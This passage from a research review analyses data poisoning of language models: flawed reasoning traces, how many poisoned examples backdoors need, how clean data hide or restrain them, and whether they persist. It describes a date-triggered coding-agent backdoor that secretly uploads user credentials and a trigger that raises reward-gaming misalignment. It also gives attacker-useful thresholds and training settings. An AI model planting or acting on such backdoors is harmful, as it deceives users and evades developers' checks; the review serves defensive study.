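| Steps deleted | 33 / 67 / 100 | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems | 33 / 67 / 100 | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |
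| Steps shuffled | 33 / 67 / 100 | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% for the model before training, but the four scores next to it average 54.2%. With the corrected average as the baseline, the model scored slightly higher, rather than slightly lower, after training on fully shuffled traces.

Training on traces with wrong answers lowered scores by only 3.2 points compared with training on correct ones, and three problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024 account for 2.5 of those points. Scores fell, rose and fell again as more keywords were removed, so differences of about 3 points are probably noise. The losses from deleting or inserting steps are much too large to be noise. Models trained on inserted steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses opened with a word like "Alternatively", which makes sense only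 after an earlier idea.

The researchers shuffled, deleted and inserted steps only in the reasoning. The written solution after it, including the final answer, stayed correct, so checking the examples against an answer key would not catch any of them. Training on them still caused a general loss of skill, but a developer would see that loss on any mathematics test.

Data that looks correct can do as much damage as flawed data. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on short solutions from a public problem collection, its average score fell to about 43.8%, lower than with any altered version except the one with fully random digits. Long traces with wrong answers were far better training material than short ordinary solutions, so the length and style of the reasoning mattered more here than whether its conclusions were true.

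### Wrong answers from a stronger model

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared flawed machine-written reasoning with correct human-written reasoning. They had Google's chat model Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each training problem and, where possible, kept one with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. Then they fine-tuned smaller models on each set.

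The table gives the results for the smallest Gemma model, which has 2 billion parameters. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, Countdown requires an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target, and MBPP requires short Python programs. The model without fine-tuning answered once from the question alone and once with four worked examples in its prompt.

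| Test | Untouched, question alone (%) | Untouched, four examples (%) | Human solutions (%) | Wrong-answer traces (%) | Right-answer traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Countdown | 0 | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| MBPP | – | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |

Each fine-tuned score is the highest that the run reached on the test at any point in training, so all of them are overstated. Training on wrong-answer traces gave higher scores than training on human solutions on all three tests where both exist, though on MATH the gap is only ten problems out of 500. An exception was a small Qwen model that already solved 53% of MATH problems. It reached 56% with human solutions and 53% with wrong-answer traces.

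When the same model writes both sets of traces, correctness still matters, sometimes a lot. Right-answer traces were better than wrong-answer ones on every test except GSM8K, where the two were close. On Countdown, using wrong-answer traces lowered the score by 20 points, and two of the other models lost 16 and 17 points in the same comparison. Countdown leaves little room for nearly right solutions because one bad operation misses the target.

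Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of wrong-answer traces. One is that machine-written text is closer to what the model being trained would write, and so easier to learn from. At the start of training, the next-token loss was 0.86 on the human solutions but 0.57 and 0.58 on the two machine-written sets. The researchers also had the large Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for the smallest Gemma model, and from 30% to 37% for one with 9 billion parameters. However, on the paper's measure of how hard text is for the model to predict, the paraphrases scored only about 3% lower than the originals, so something else about them may have helped.

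The other explanation is that a wrong answer usually follows from mostly sound reasoning. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from the large Gemma model, and six had only minor problems. One problem was to count the four-course programmes that include English and at least one mathematics course. A wrong-answer trace split the cases properly but counted 6 instead of 3 in two of them, and so got 15 instead of 9. Another trace counted some programmes more than once and reached 9 only by luck. Four of the ten right-answer traces had faulty reasoning of this kind.

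Another experiment separates the two explanations fairly well. The researchers asked the large Gemma model for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. One solution to a question about lemonade multiplied a ratio by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed the flawed solutions with right-answer traces in different proportions and trained the smallest model on MATH again.

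| Share of thoroughly flawed traces (%) | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23 |
| 25 | 18 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 75 | 12 |
| 100 | 8 |

The starting loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 for all the mixtures, so they were about equally close to the model's own style. Accuracy still fell from 23% to 8%, below the untouched model's 12%. Closeness may explain why machine-written text works better than human text as training data, but it doesn't protect a model from bad reasoning, because the model still needs some sound steps to learn from.

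### The unfiltered set in Hint Tuning

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report an even more striking result in *Hint Tuning*, though it is weaker evidence. To get reasoning models to use fewer tokens, they had a model write new reasoning for 1,000 problems and shortened it where a simpler model could manage with less. In a side experiment, they compared training on all 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer, using two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, as tests.

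| Training data | Examples | AIME25 (%) | HMMT25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| All traces | 1,000 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Correct traces only | 421 | 43.3 | 33.3 |

The model trained on the unfiltered set scored higher on both tests, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning process matters more than the outcome. But each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems. The original model also did much better on AIME25 than either trained version, partly because training had shortened the trained models' reasoning.

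The larger gap may not be real. Each score in the side experiment corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, as it would if the model attempted each problem once. The paper's main results average 16 attempts per problem. They include Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose untouched scores closely match those in the table. With the full method, that model scores only 32.7% on HMMT25, about the same as with the correct traces in the side experiment.

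The unfiltered set also had more than twice as many examples. Size alone might not matter much, because in another of the paper's experiments a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on an earlier AIME after training on 500 examples and 52.5% after 1,000. But filtering removed many of the long traces on hard problems. This left the correct-only set smaller, easier and more uniform, and any of these differences could have lowered its score. A fair comparison would use a correct and an incorrect trace of similar length for each problem.

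### Scattered and directed errors

These results are compatible with successful poisoning if the effect of errors depends on whether they all support the same wrong conclusion. Errors that do are called directed, and errors that lead to many different wrong conclusions are called scattered.

The random digits show why this could make a difference. Suppose a share *c* of the digits is replaced by random ones from 0 to 9. A replaced digit is still right one time in ten, so the training text contains

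right digit: 1 − 0.9c; each particular wrong digit: 0.1c

When 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7%. Next-token training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, so the right digit should remain the most likely choice. At 100%, every digit appears 10% of the time and the text contains no arithmetic. That would explain why accuracy held at 62.0% with 70% replaced but collapsed to 2.7% with all replaced. If 70% of the digits had instead changed to one particular wrong digit, that digit would have outnumbered the right one by more than two to one. This calculation is simplified, since no sum appears often enough in training for a model to learn its digit frequencies directly, but it matches the pattern in the results.

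Scattered errors spread probability across many wrong answers rather than cancelling out, so no single wrong answer beats the right one. They can still do harm when they crowd out the sound steps, as happened with the thoroughly flawed solutions.

In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), models trained to classify text usually did better with explanations made of shuffled or loosely related words than with no explanation. Coherent explanations worked best, and completely random words gave no reliable benefit. Meaningless text can't support a wrong label, and the added length evidently did no harm by itself.

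*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader rewards a model's answers. When the grader accepted every wrong answer that contained a certain word, training collapsed. When it accepted 80% of them, training slowed but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error. A consistent error gave the model a rule to learn. However, a grader that errs less consistently also errs less often, so consistency may not be the only cause.

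The synthetic documents about cakes were directed in this sense, as were the chemistry examples that promoted NordVPN. The fever experiment is harder to classify. Its poisoned questions shared a subject, but each had its own wrong answer and explanation, and Xie and colleagues don't describe them as supporting one false conclusion. By that standard the errors were scattered and should have done little harm. But the model that wrote them might have repeated the same few misconceptions, which would make them partly directed. Counting the distinct false claims in the 125 explanations would show whether it did.

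### Procedures and facts

The difference may instead lie in what the tests measure. A mathematics problem supplies the numbers, and the model has to apply a method it has mostly learned already. A training example containing 1 + 1 = 3 contradicts a vast amount of earlier training text. A question about typhoid requires the model to recall a fact that far fewer texts support.

Li and colleagues found some support for the first half of this argument. A model learned long reasoning about as well with LoRA, which trains few parameters, as with full fine-tuning. They suggest that the model was learning patterns of reasoning rather than a large body of knowledge. If so, false statements in the examples would matter less, as long as the pattern was intact.

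But the thoroughly flawed solutions did lower accuracy on MATH, and corrupted examples did the same for school mathematics in the experiment by Misra, Vinod and Dai. The 125 wrong medical answers without explanations had no measurable effect, so the medical facts were not easy to damage. Many medical exam questions also require reasoning about a case, so the fever test doesn't measure recall alone.

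The order of the reasoning and the answer could also matter. The mathematics models reasoned before they answered, so they had a chance to recover, and diverted reasoning often leaves the final answer unchanged. The fever model had to name its choice first. The models also had different starting points. The mathematics models had a new skill to gain, which could hide some harm, while the medical model already scored about 80% and gained nothing from its clean examples.

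### Separating the explanations

An experiment could vary the direction of the errors and the type of knowledge independently. It would use four sets of poisoned examples, with equal numbers of errors, equally long explanations and the same clean data.

| | Scattered errors | Directed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure (multiplication) | A different slip in each solution | The same false rule in every solution |
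| Facts (fever) | A different false claim in each explanation | The same false claim in every explanation |

The right-hand column should show more harm in both rows if direction matters, and the fever row should show more harm in both columns if the type of knowledge matters. All the models should answer in the same format, and the researchers should record which wrong answers the models give, because a directed error should produce a particular one.

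Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a case close to the procedure row. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in the other every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

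Part of that gap comes from the splitting of wrong answers, so Krestnikov also measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / ( P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ) ), summed over every error the generator could make

A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent rule. It therefore had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but did not prefer them over the consistent rule. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. When the consistent rule appeared in 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

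Krestnikov has no tested explanation for one exception, in which a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct version with 55.6% of the probability. Better controls also contradicted three claims in an earlier version of the paper, including the idea that a more complicated false rule is easier for a model to reject, and he withdrew them.

To test facts, he replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models preferred the true paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7% of comparisons, about what guessing would give. The version with random replacements can't be used as the scattered case, because with thousands of possible names almost any model will rank the true paragraph above one particular false one.

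Krestnikov's models also started with no knowledge. A model that can already answer questions about multiplication or typhoid correctly begins fine-tuning with a strong bias toward the right answer, so directed errors have to outweigh both that bias and the correct examples in the data.

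## How many poisoned examples it takes, and what clean data do

Papers report the amount of poison either as a number of examples or as a share of the dataset. In a dataset of fixed size the two change together, so an experiment can separate their effects only by varying the amount of clean data. Such experiments have led to three claims that seem to conflict: that only the number of poisoned examples matters, that their share matters, and that clean data weaken the poison.

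The claim about the count is well supported for backdoors. The share of poisoned examples matters when the poison has no trigger and competes with clean examples on similar questions, as in the fever experiment. Clean data weaken that kind of poison, but they can leave a backdoor intact, confine it to its trigger, or even be necessary for it to work.

### A near-constant count for backdoors

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

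The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, because the researchers followed the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The 250 documents therefore made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Because the experiment tested so few amounts of poison, it can only place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents, and the threshold could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. But the models learned the backdoor at similar points in training, which suggests that the real differences are small.

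The fine-tuning experiments varied the clean data more directly. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. The dataset contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and compliant answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack worked with a given number of poisoned examples.

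Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to these results. For β poisoned examples in a dataset of *n* examples,

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the count rises by only about four. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the exact figures matter less than how slowly the count grows.

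They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's public fine-tuning service to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. An untrusted contributor who supplied 0.1% of a 100,000-example dataset would supply 100 examples, enough for this attack.

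In the Llama experiment, the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so only the ordinary instructions increased as the dataset grew. Those instructions don't teach the model how to handle a harmful request. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unrelated clean data don't dilute a backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of 100,000 refusals.

Clean data had more influence when they came before the poison. When all the poisoned examples came at the end, it took more of them to poison a model that had already trained on 10,000 clean examples than one that had trained on 1,000. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

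### A more elaborate backdoor

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most, but they needed many more. They fine-tuned a model that does software work by issuing commands on the user's computer. When the date in its instructions fell in 2026, the poisoned model added a command that uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with a different year and the extra command.

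The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the malicious command appeared in at least 90% of the conversations with the trigger. The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more.

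They also grouped the runs by poison share. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Poison share (%) | Runs | Backdoor installed | Installed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–25 | 29 | 2 | 7 |
| 25–35 | 48 | 22 | 46 |
| 35–45 | 17 | 6 | 35 |
| 45–55 | 25 | 12 | 48 |
| 55–65 | 20 | 17 | 85 |
| 65–100 | 4 | 4 | 100 |

In this grouping, installation rises from none of the runs to all of them, except for one fall between two groups that could easily be due to chance. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say the grouping shows no steady trend. The rise doesn't refute the count rule, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and so the runs with the highest poisoned shares usually had the highest counts as well. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, which is better evidence for the count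 rule than the lack of a smooth trend.

Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in random seed had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which attacks had failed. An experiment with only one run at each dose could misplace the threshold.

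Clean data clearly affected when the malicious command appeared. The next table covers only the 63 runs in which the backdoor installed.

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor | Runs that misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests | Median misfire rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94 |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86 |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3 |

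With few clean examples, the model learned to upload credentials at almost every request, regardless of the year that was supposed to trigger it. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor behaved normally on ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs clean examples, and a victim's large clean dataset may provide them without the attacker having to add any.

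### Why the constant differs between behaviours

"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly changes as clean data are added. The number still differs between attacks. About 30 examples were enough to make Llama comply with harmful requests, 50 to 90 made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German, and the credential upload took around 1,000.

The amount the model has to learn may explain part of the difference. A chat model can already write German and describe harmful acts, so the poison only has to connect an existing ability to a trigger. For the upload, the model has to learn an exact command it has never seen and place it next to the command the user asked for. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also used different models, training settings and definitions of success. Souly and colleagues list the effect of a behaviour's complexity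 as an open question.

Changing the training settings alone can change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, so each example has more effect at a higher rate. An attacker who doesn't control the victim's settings can't know the required number in advance.

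The number of updates that include poison may also matter more than the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues resumed pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned examples making up 10, 25 or 50% of some batches. When these batches contained a higher share of poison, the attack needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Each batch produces one update, so ten poisoned examples affect only one update if they share a batch, rather than ten if they are spread over ten batches. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of poisoned updates, but they did not test this separately.

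### When clean data create the backdoor

In those experiments, the poisoned examples could work without depending much on clean data. But Clarke and colleagues found cases in which the same poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

The main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that the output doesn't visibly contain. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. For the clean examples, the same model wrote number lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

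A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of Michael's poisoned lists never replied in German to ordinary questions. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it replied in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates still gave 0%, so longer training doesn't explain the change. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave at most 4%.

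With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German replies rose and then fell as the share of poisoned examples grew. It was 0% with no poisoned examples, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% again when all were. In a repeat with newly generated data, the rate was only 36.7% when 30% were poisoned, and it peaked when 35% were. The rise and fall is therefore more dependable than the exact height or position of the peak.

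The effect also occurs without hidden signals in number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned examples asked for the name of a bird and gave an obsolete name from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The user in these examples was called Michael, while the clean examples used other user names and gave bird names still in use. When the prompt mentioned Michael, Qwen3-8B trained on 600 poisoned examples alone answered general questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9%.

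These rates are probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had counted as 19th-century in runs with another model, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The rest mostly contained stray archaic fragments. But the fragments also appeared only with Michael's name, so the trigger had an effect even if the persona was weaker than reported.

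The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour, though on a smaller scale. The poisoned examples were answers that gamed the stated marking criterion, such as a definition made up almost entirely of keywords. Their trigger was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. Every dataset had 970 examples.

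When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the trigger, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%. Under the ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a developer who tested only that prompt would have missed the increase.

These figures come from the point in each training run when the model was most misaligned, which inflates them slightly. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% measured the same way, so choosing that point can't explain the 15.7%.

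### Which clean data have this effect

Clean examples helped most when they resembled the poisoned ones in task and format but lacked the trigger and the trait. The researchers tested this in the misalignment experiment by keeping the 194 poisoned examples and replacing the clean ones.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the trigger (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7 |
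| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7 |
| Programming instructions (CodeAlpaca-20k) | 8.8 |
| Science and logic questions (Open-Platypus) | 7.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.0 |
| None (all 970 examples poisoned) | 6.7 |

In the number-list experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German replies to 0%. In the bird experiment, the clean data that worked best gave the modern names of the same birds that the poisoned examples called by obsolete names, while general instructions had no effect. A model can learn most about the trigger from pairs of examples that differ in little besides the trigger.

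The trigger was also necessary. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every number-list example, the rate of German replies fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

Adding clean lists did not make up for having too few poisoned ones. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists produced 18% German replies and 400 produced none. Adding more clean lists to the 500 poisoned ones lowered the rate, apparently because many batches then contained no poison. This limit doesn't apply to all poisoning. In the largest Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, on the order of 30 poisoned examples among 100,000 were enough, although 30 would amount to only about one per hundred batches. Those examples showed the wanted behaviour openly, whereas each number list carried only a faint trace of it, which may be why the lists needed a higher concentration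 of poison.

### A regression model with small numbers

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the model being trained can attribute the trait to either. Let *t* be the amount of the trait it attributes to the task and *g* the amount it attributes to the trigger, on a scale where each poisoned example shows one unit. Leaving out random noise, training chooses the *t* and *g* that minimize

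n_p (1 − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g²

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.

The first term is smallest when *t* and *g* add up to the trait in the poisoned examples. The second term comes from the clean examples, which contain the task without the trait and so push *t* towards zero. The factor *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned data except for the trigger and the trait. The last two terms penalize any change from the original model. The constant *c* is much larger than *a* because a name is a small part of the prompt, so the weights have to change more for the name to produce the trait.

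The solution for the trigger is

g = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c) )

Taking a = 1, c = 9 and q = 1 keeps the arithmetic small.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

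With only ten poisoned examples, any weights on the task and the trigger that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. The penalty determines which weights result, and it gives the task nine times the weight of the trigger. Adding ninety clean examples rules out that split because they show the task without the trait, so only the trigger can explain the poisoned examples.

The researchers tested their models with ordinary questions that mention Michael but contain no number lists, so the test can detect only *g*. Poison on its own looks harmless in this test because the model has learned to associate the trait with a task that the test leaves out.

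The last four rows keep the total at 100 and reproduce the rise and fall as the poison share increases. They also show why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed. With a single poisoned example, *g* can't exceed 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, however many clean examples there are. When clean data match the poison less closely, the peak moves to a lower poison share. With *q* = 0.25, the peak is at one-third poison, close to the 30 to 35% in the experiments. But nobody measured *q* independently, so that agreement is weak support.

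Measurements inside the trained models provide some better evidence. The researchers recorded how the original model's internal state changes when it is told to answer in German, then measured how far two fine-tuned models had moved in that direction. The model trained only on poison had moved a little on every prompt, by 100 units with Michael's name and 51 with other names. The model trained on the mixture had moved by 600 units with Michael's name and about 30 with other names. This is roughly what the regression model predicts, but the comparison rests on a single trained model of each kind.

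Some results don't fit the equation. Under it, adding more poison can't plant a backdoor without clean data, yet Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and did so every time after 200,000. The optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into changes in the weights, also matters. With the simplest optimizer, the number lists never produced a German reply. The researchers call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

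The same equations can explain why the credential backdoor misfired when clean data were scarce, though this is an inference that neither paper makes. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their models on the kind of software task they had poisoned, so the malicious behaviour has strength *t* + *g* with the trigger and *t* without it. In the small example, ten poisoned examples alone give strengths of 0.92 with the trigger and 0.83 without it, so the model misbehaves almost regardless of the trigger. Adding 90 clean examples lowers these strengths to 0.55 and 0.05. Clean data therefore appear to create a backdoor when the test leaves out the poisoned task, and to restrain one when the test includes it.

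### Poison without a trigger

The medical poison had no trigger. Taking the trigger out of the equation removes *g*, and the solution becomes

t = n_p / ( n_p + q n_c + a )

This step goes beyond what Clarke and colleagues worked out, but it shows how their results can agree with the fever experiment. Ten poisoned examples alone give a value of 0.91. Adding 90 similar clean examples lowers it to 0.10, while adding 90 wholly unrelated ones leaves it at 0.91. With a trigger, the same 90 similar examples raise the effect from 0.09 to 0.50. The model can fit both kinds of example by treating Michael differently from everyone else. Without a trigger it can't do this, so clean and poisoned examples push the same answers in opposite directions.

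The formula may also explain why the fever attack seemed to need both a minimum number and a minimum share of poisoned examples. When similar clean examples are plentiful, the result is close to the poison's share of the relevant data. The count matters more when they are scarce, because the poison has to overcome *a*, here the resistance of what the model already knew. The clean medical questions would count as partly similar because, although they weren't about fever, they had the same format and drew on related knowledge. This is only a possible explanation, since the fever scores are too noisy to test the formula.

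An experiment by Clarke and colleagues supports the contrast more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which can make a model misaligned on many kinds of questions, and used general instructions as the clean data.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | Misaligned with the trigger (%) | Misaligned without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | – | 19.0–25.0 |
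| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4 |
| 1,500 | A prompt telling the model to be malicious | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2 | 3.3–5.4 |
| 6,000 | A meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5 | At most 3.6 |

The clean data brought misalignment back to about the untrained model's 4.8% when the poison had no trigger. When it had one, the same amount of clean data did not remove the harm, which appeared only when the trigger was present. The malicious prompt in the third row may itself have raised the rate, but the tag in the fourth row had no meaning that could have done so. The fourth row also used four times as much poison as the third, so the two triggers can't be compared.

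The clean data in this experiment had nothing to do with finance, but they still erased the effect because the harm had spread to general questions, and the clean examples showed the model how to answer those. So whether clean data are relevant depends on the kinds of questions where the planted behaviour appears, as well as on the subject of the poison.

Other work also suggests that poisoned and clean data compete when there is no trigger. In *Layer of Truth*, planted answers became more common as the share of false statements rose. Clarke and colleagues cite a subliminal-learning study by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) in which a hidden preference almost vanished once a quarter of the data came from a model without that preference.

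The division between poison with and without a trigger has at least one exception. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the human ratings that developers use to train a model to give preferred answers, and their backdoor failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the ratings. This training first builds a separate model that predicts which answer people prefer, then uses its scores to adjust the language model. A rule found for examples that a model imitates directly may not apply here.

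### Model size

An early concern was that larger models would be easier to poison. Experiments by Wan and colleagues in 2023 suggested this, and Bowen and colleagues concluded the same in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), which Souly and colleagues cite.

The later pre-training results give less reason to worry about model size, because 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the larger models were also trained on more clean text, which might have offset a greater tendency to learn from few examples. To test the effect of clean text separately, the researchers trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount, and the attack worked about as well each time. This suggests that neither model size nor the amount of clean text made much difference to this backdoor, at least in smaller models, though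 the two effects may have partly cancelled out in the larger ones.

An attack that needs 250 documents regardless of model size is easier to carry out against larger models. These models usually train on bigger datasets, which give an attacker more places to insert the documents.

Larger models have mostly been at least as vulnerable to other kinds of poison, including planted facts and the advertisements hidden in chemistry reasoning. Both attacks depend on abilities that small models may lack, such as connecting a fact to a new situation or following long reasoning to its conclusion.

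Comparisons between model families are less informative. Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned number lists, while the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand. The models also differed in their original training, fine-tuning settings and dataset sizes, so the gap can't be attributed to the number of parameters.

Accuracy can also make a small model look more resistant than it is. Suppose that a model knows the share *k* of the answers to a five-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

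k + (1 − k)/5

On a test where guessing is expected to score 20%, a model that has learned 10% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 28%, and a model that has learned 75% scores 80%. Poisoning that erased everything they had learned would lower the first score by 8 points and the second by 60. If poisoning erases the same fraction of what each model has learned, the model that learned more will therefore show the larger fall, even though its proportional loss is the same.

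This can't fully explain why the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on fever questions did not change. Its starting score of 65.6% implies that it could answer about 57% of the questions without guessing, compared with about 75% for the 4-billion-parameter model. With 500 poisoned examples, the larger model's score fell 13.7 points, which implies that it lost about 23% of the answers it could give without guessing. The same proportional loss would have lowered the smaller model's score by about 10 points. With 183 questions, that is about two standard errors, so chance is a possible but fairly unlikely explanation.

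Attack success rate would be a more direct measure here than accuracy. It can rise even when the model hadn't learned the right answer before, because poisoning can turn a random guess into a confident mistake. If the model was already getting those questions wrong, it could learn a falsehood without any fall in accuracy.

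## Whether the change survives further training

People who download a fine-tuned model, or train one on a public dataset, often train it again on their own data. Persistence is how much of the planted change remains after that later training. It is different from whether a model still states an implanted fact after a user argues against it, since conversation does not change the weights, and from the effect of mixing clean data with the poisoned data.

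Whether a planted behaviour survives further training seems to depend mostly on what the later data cover. Training on correct examples of the attacked task can remove a simple backdoor almost completely, while training on other subjects often leaves a planted behaviour in place. Most of the evidence concerns triggers, and much less is known about planted false facts.

### Measuring persistence

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured persistence by dividing the attack success rate after the later training by the rate before it:

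persistence = S_after / S_before

The result means little unless the kind and amount of later data are also known. With a false fact, the ratio also needs a baseline. If unpoisoned models give the false answer at a rate of S_clean, the share of the planted effect that remains is

(S_after − S_clean) / (S_before − S_clean)

Suppose further training reduces the false answer from 60% to 30% of responses, and an unpoisoned model gives it 20% of the time. Only a quarter of the planted effect remains, because the excess over the unpoisoned model has fallen from 40 percentage points to 10. Dividing 30% by 60% would overstate the remaining effect as half.

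The number of attempts matters too. Some researchers ask for several answers to each prompt and count a success if any of them shows the planted behaviour. If each answer shows it with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* answers is

1 − (1 − s)^k

Take a model whose success rate per answer falls from 50% to 5% on every prompt.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) | Persistence (%) |
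|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| At least one success in 32 answers | 100 | 81 | 81 |

Later training seems to have nearly removed the behaviour by the first measure, but most of it seems to have survived by the second. The first measure better reflects the risk to a user who asks once, while the second is more relevant to an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger.

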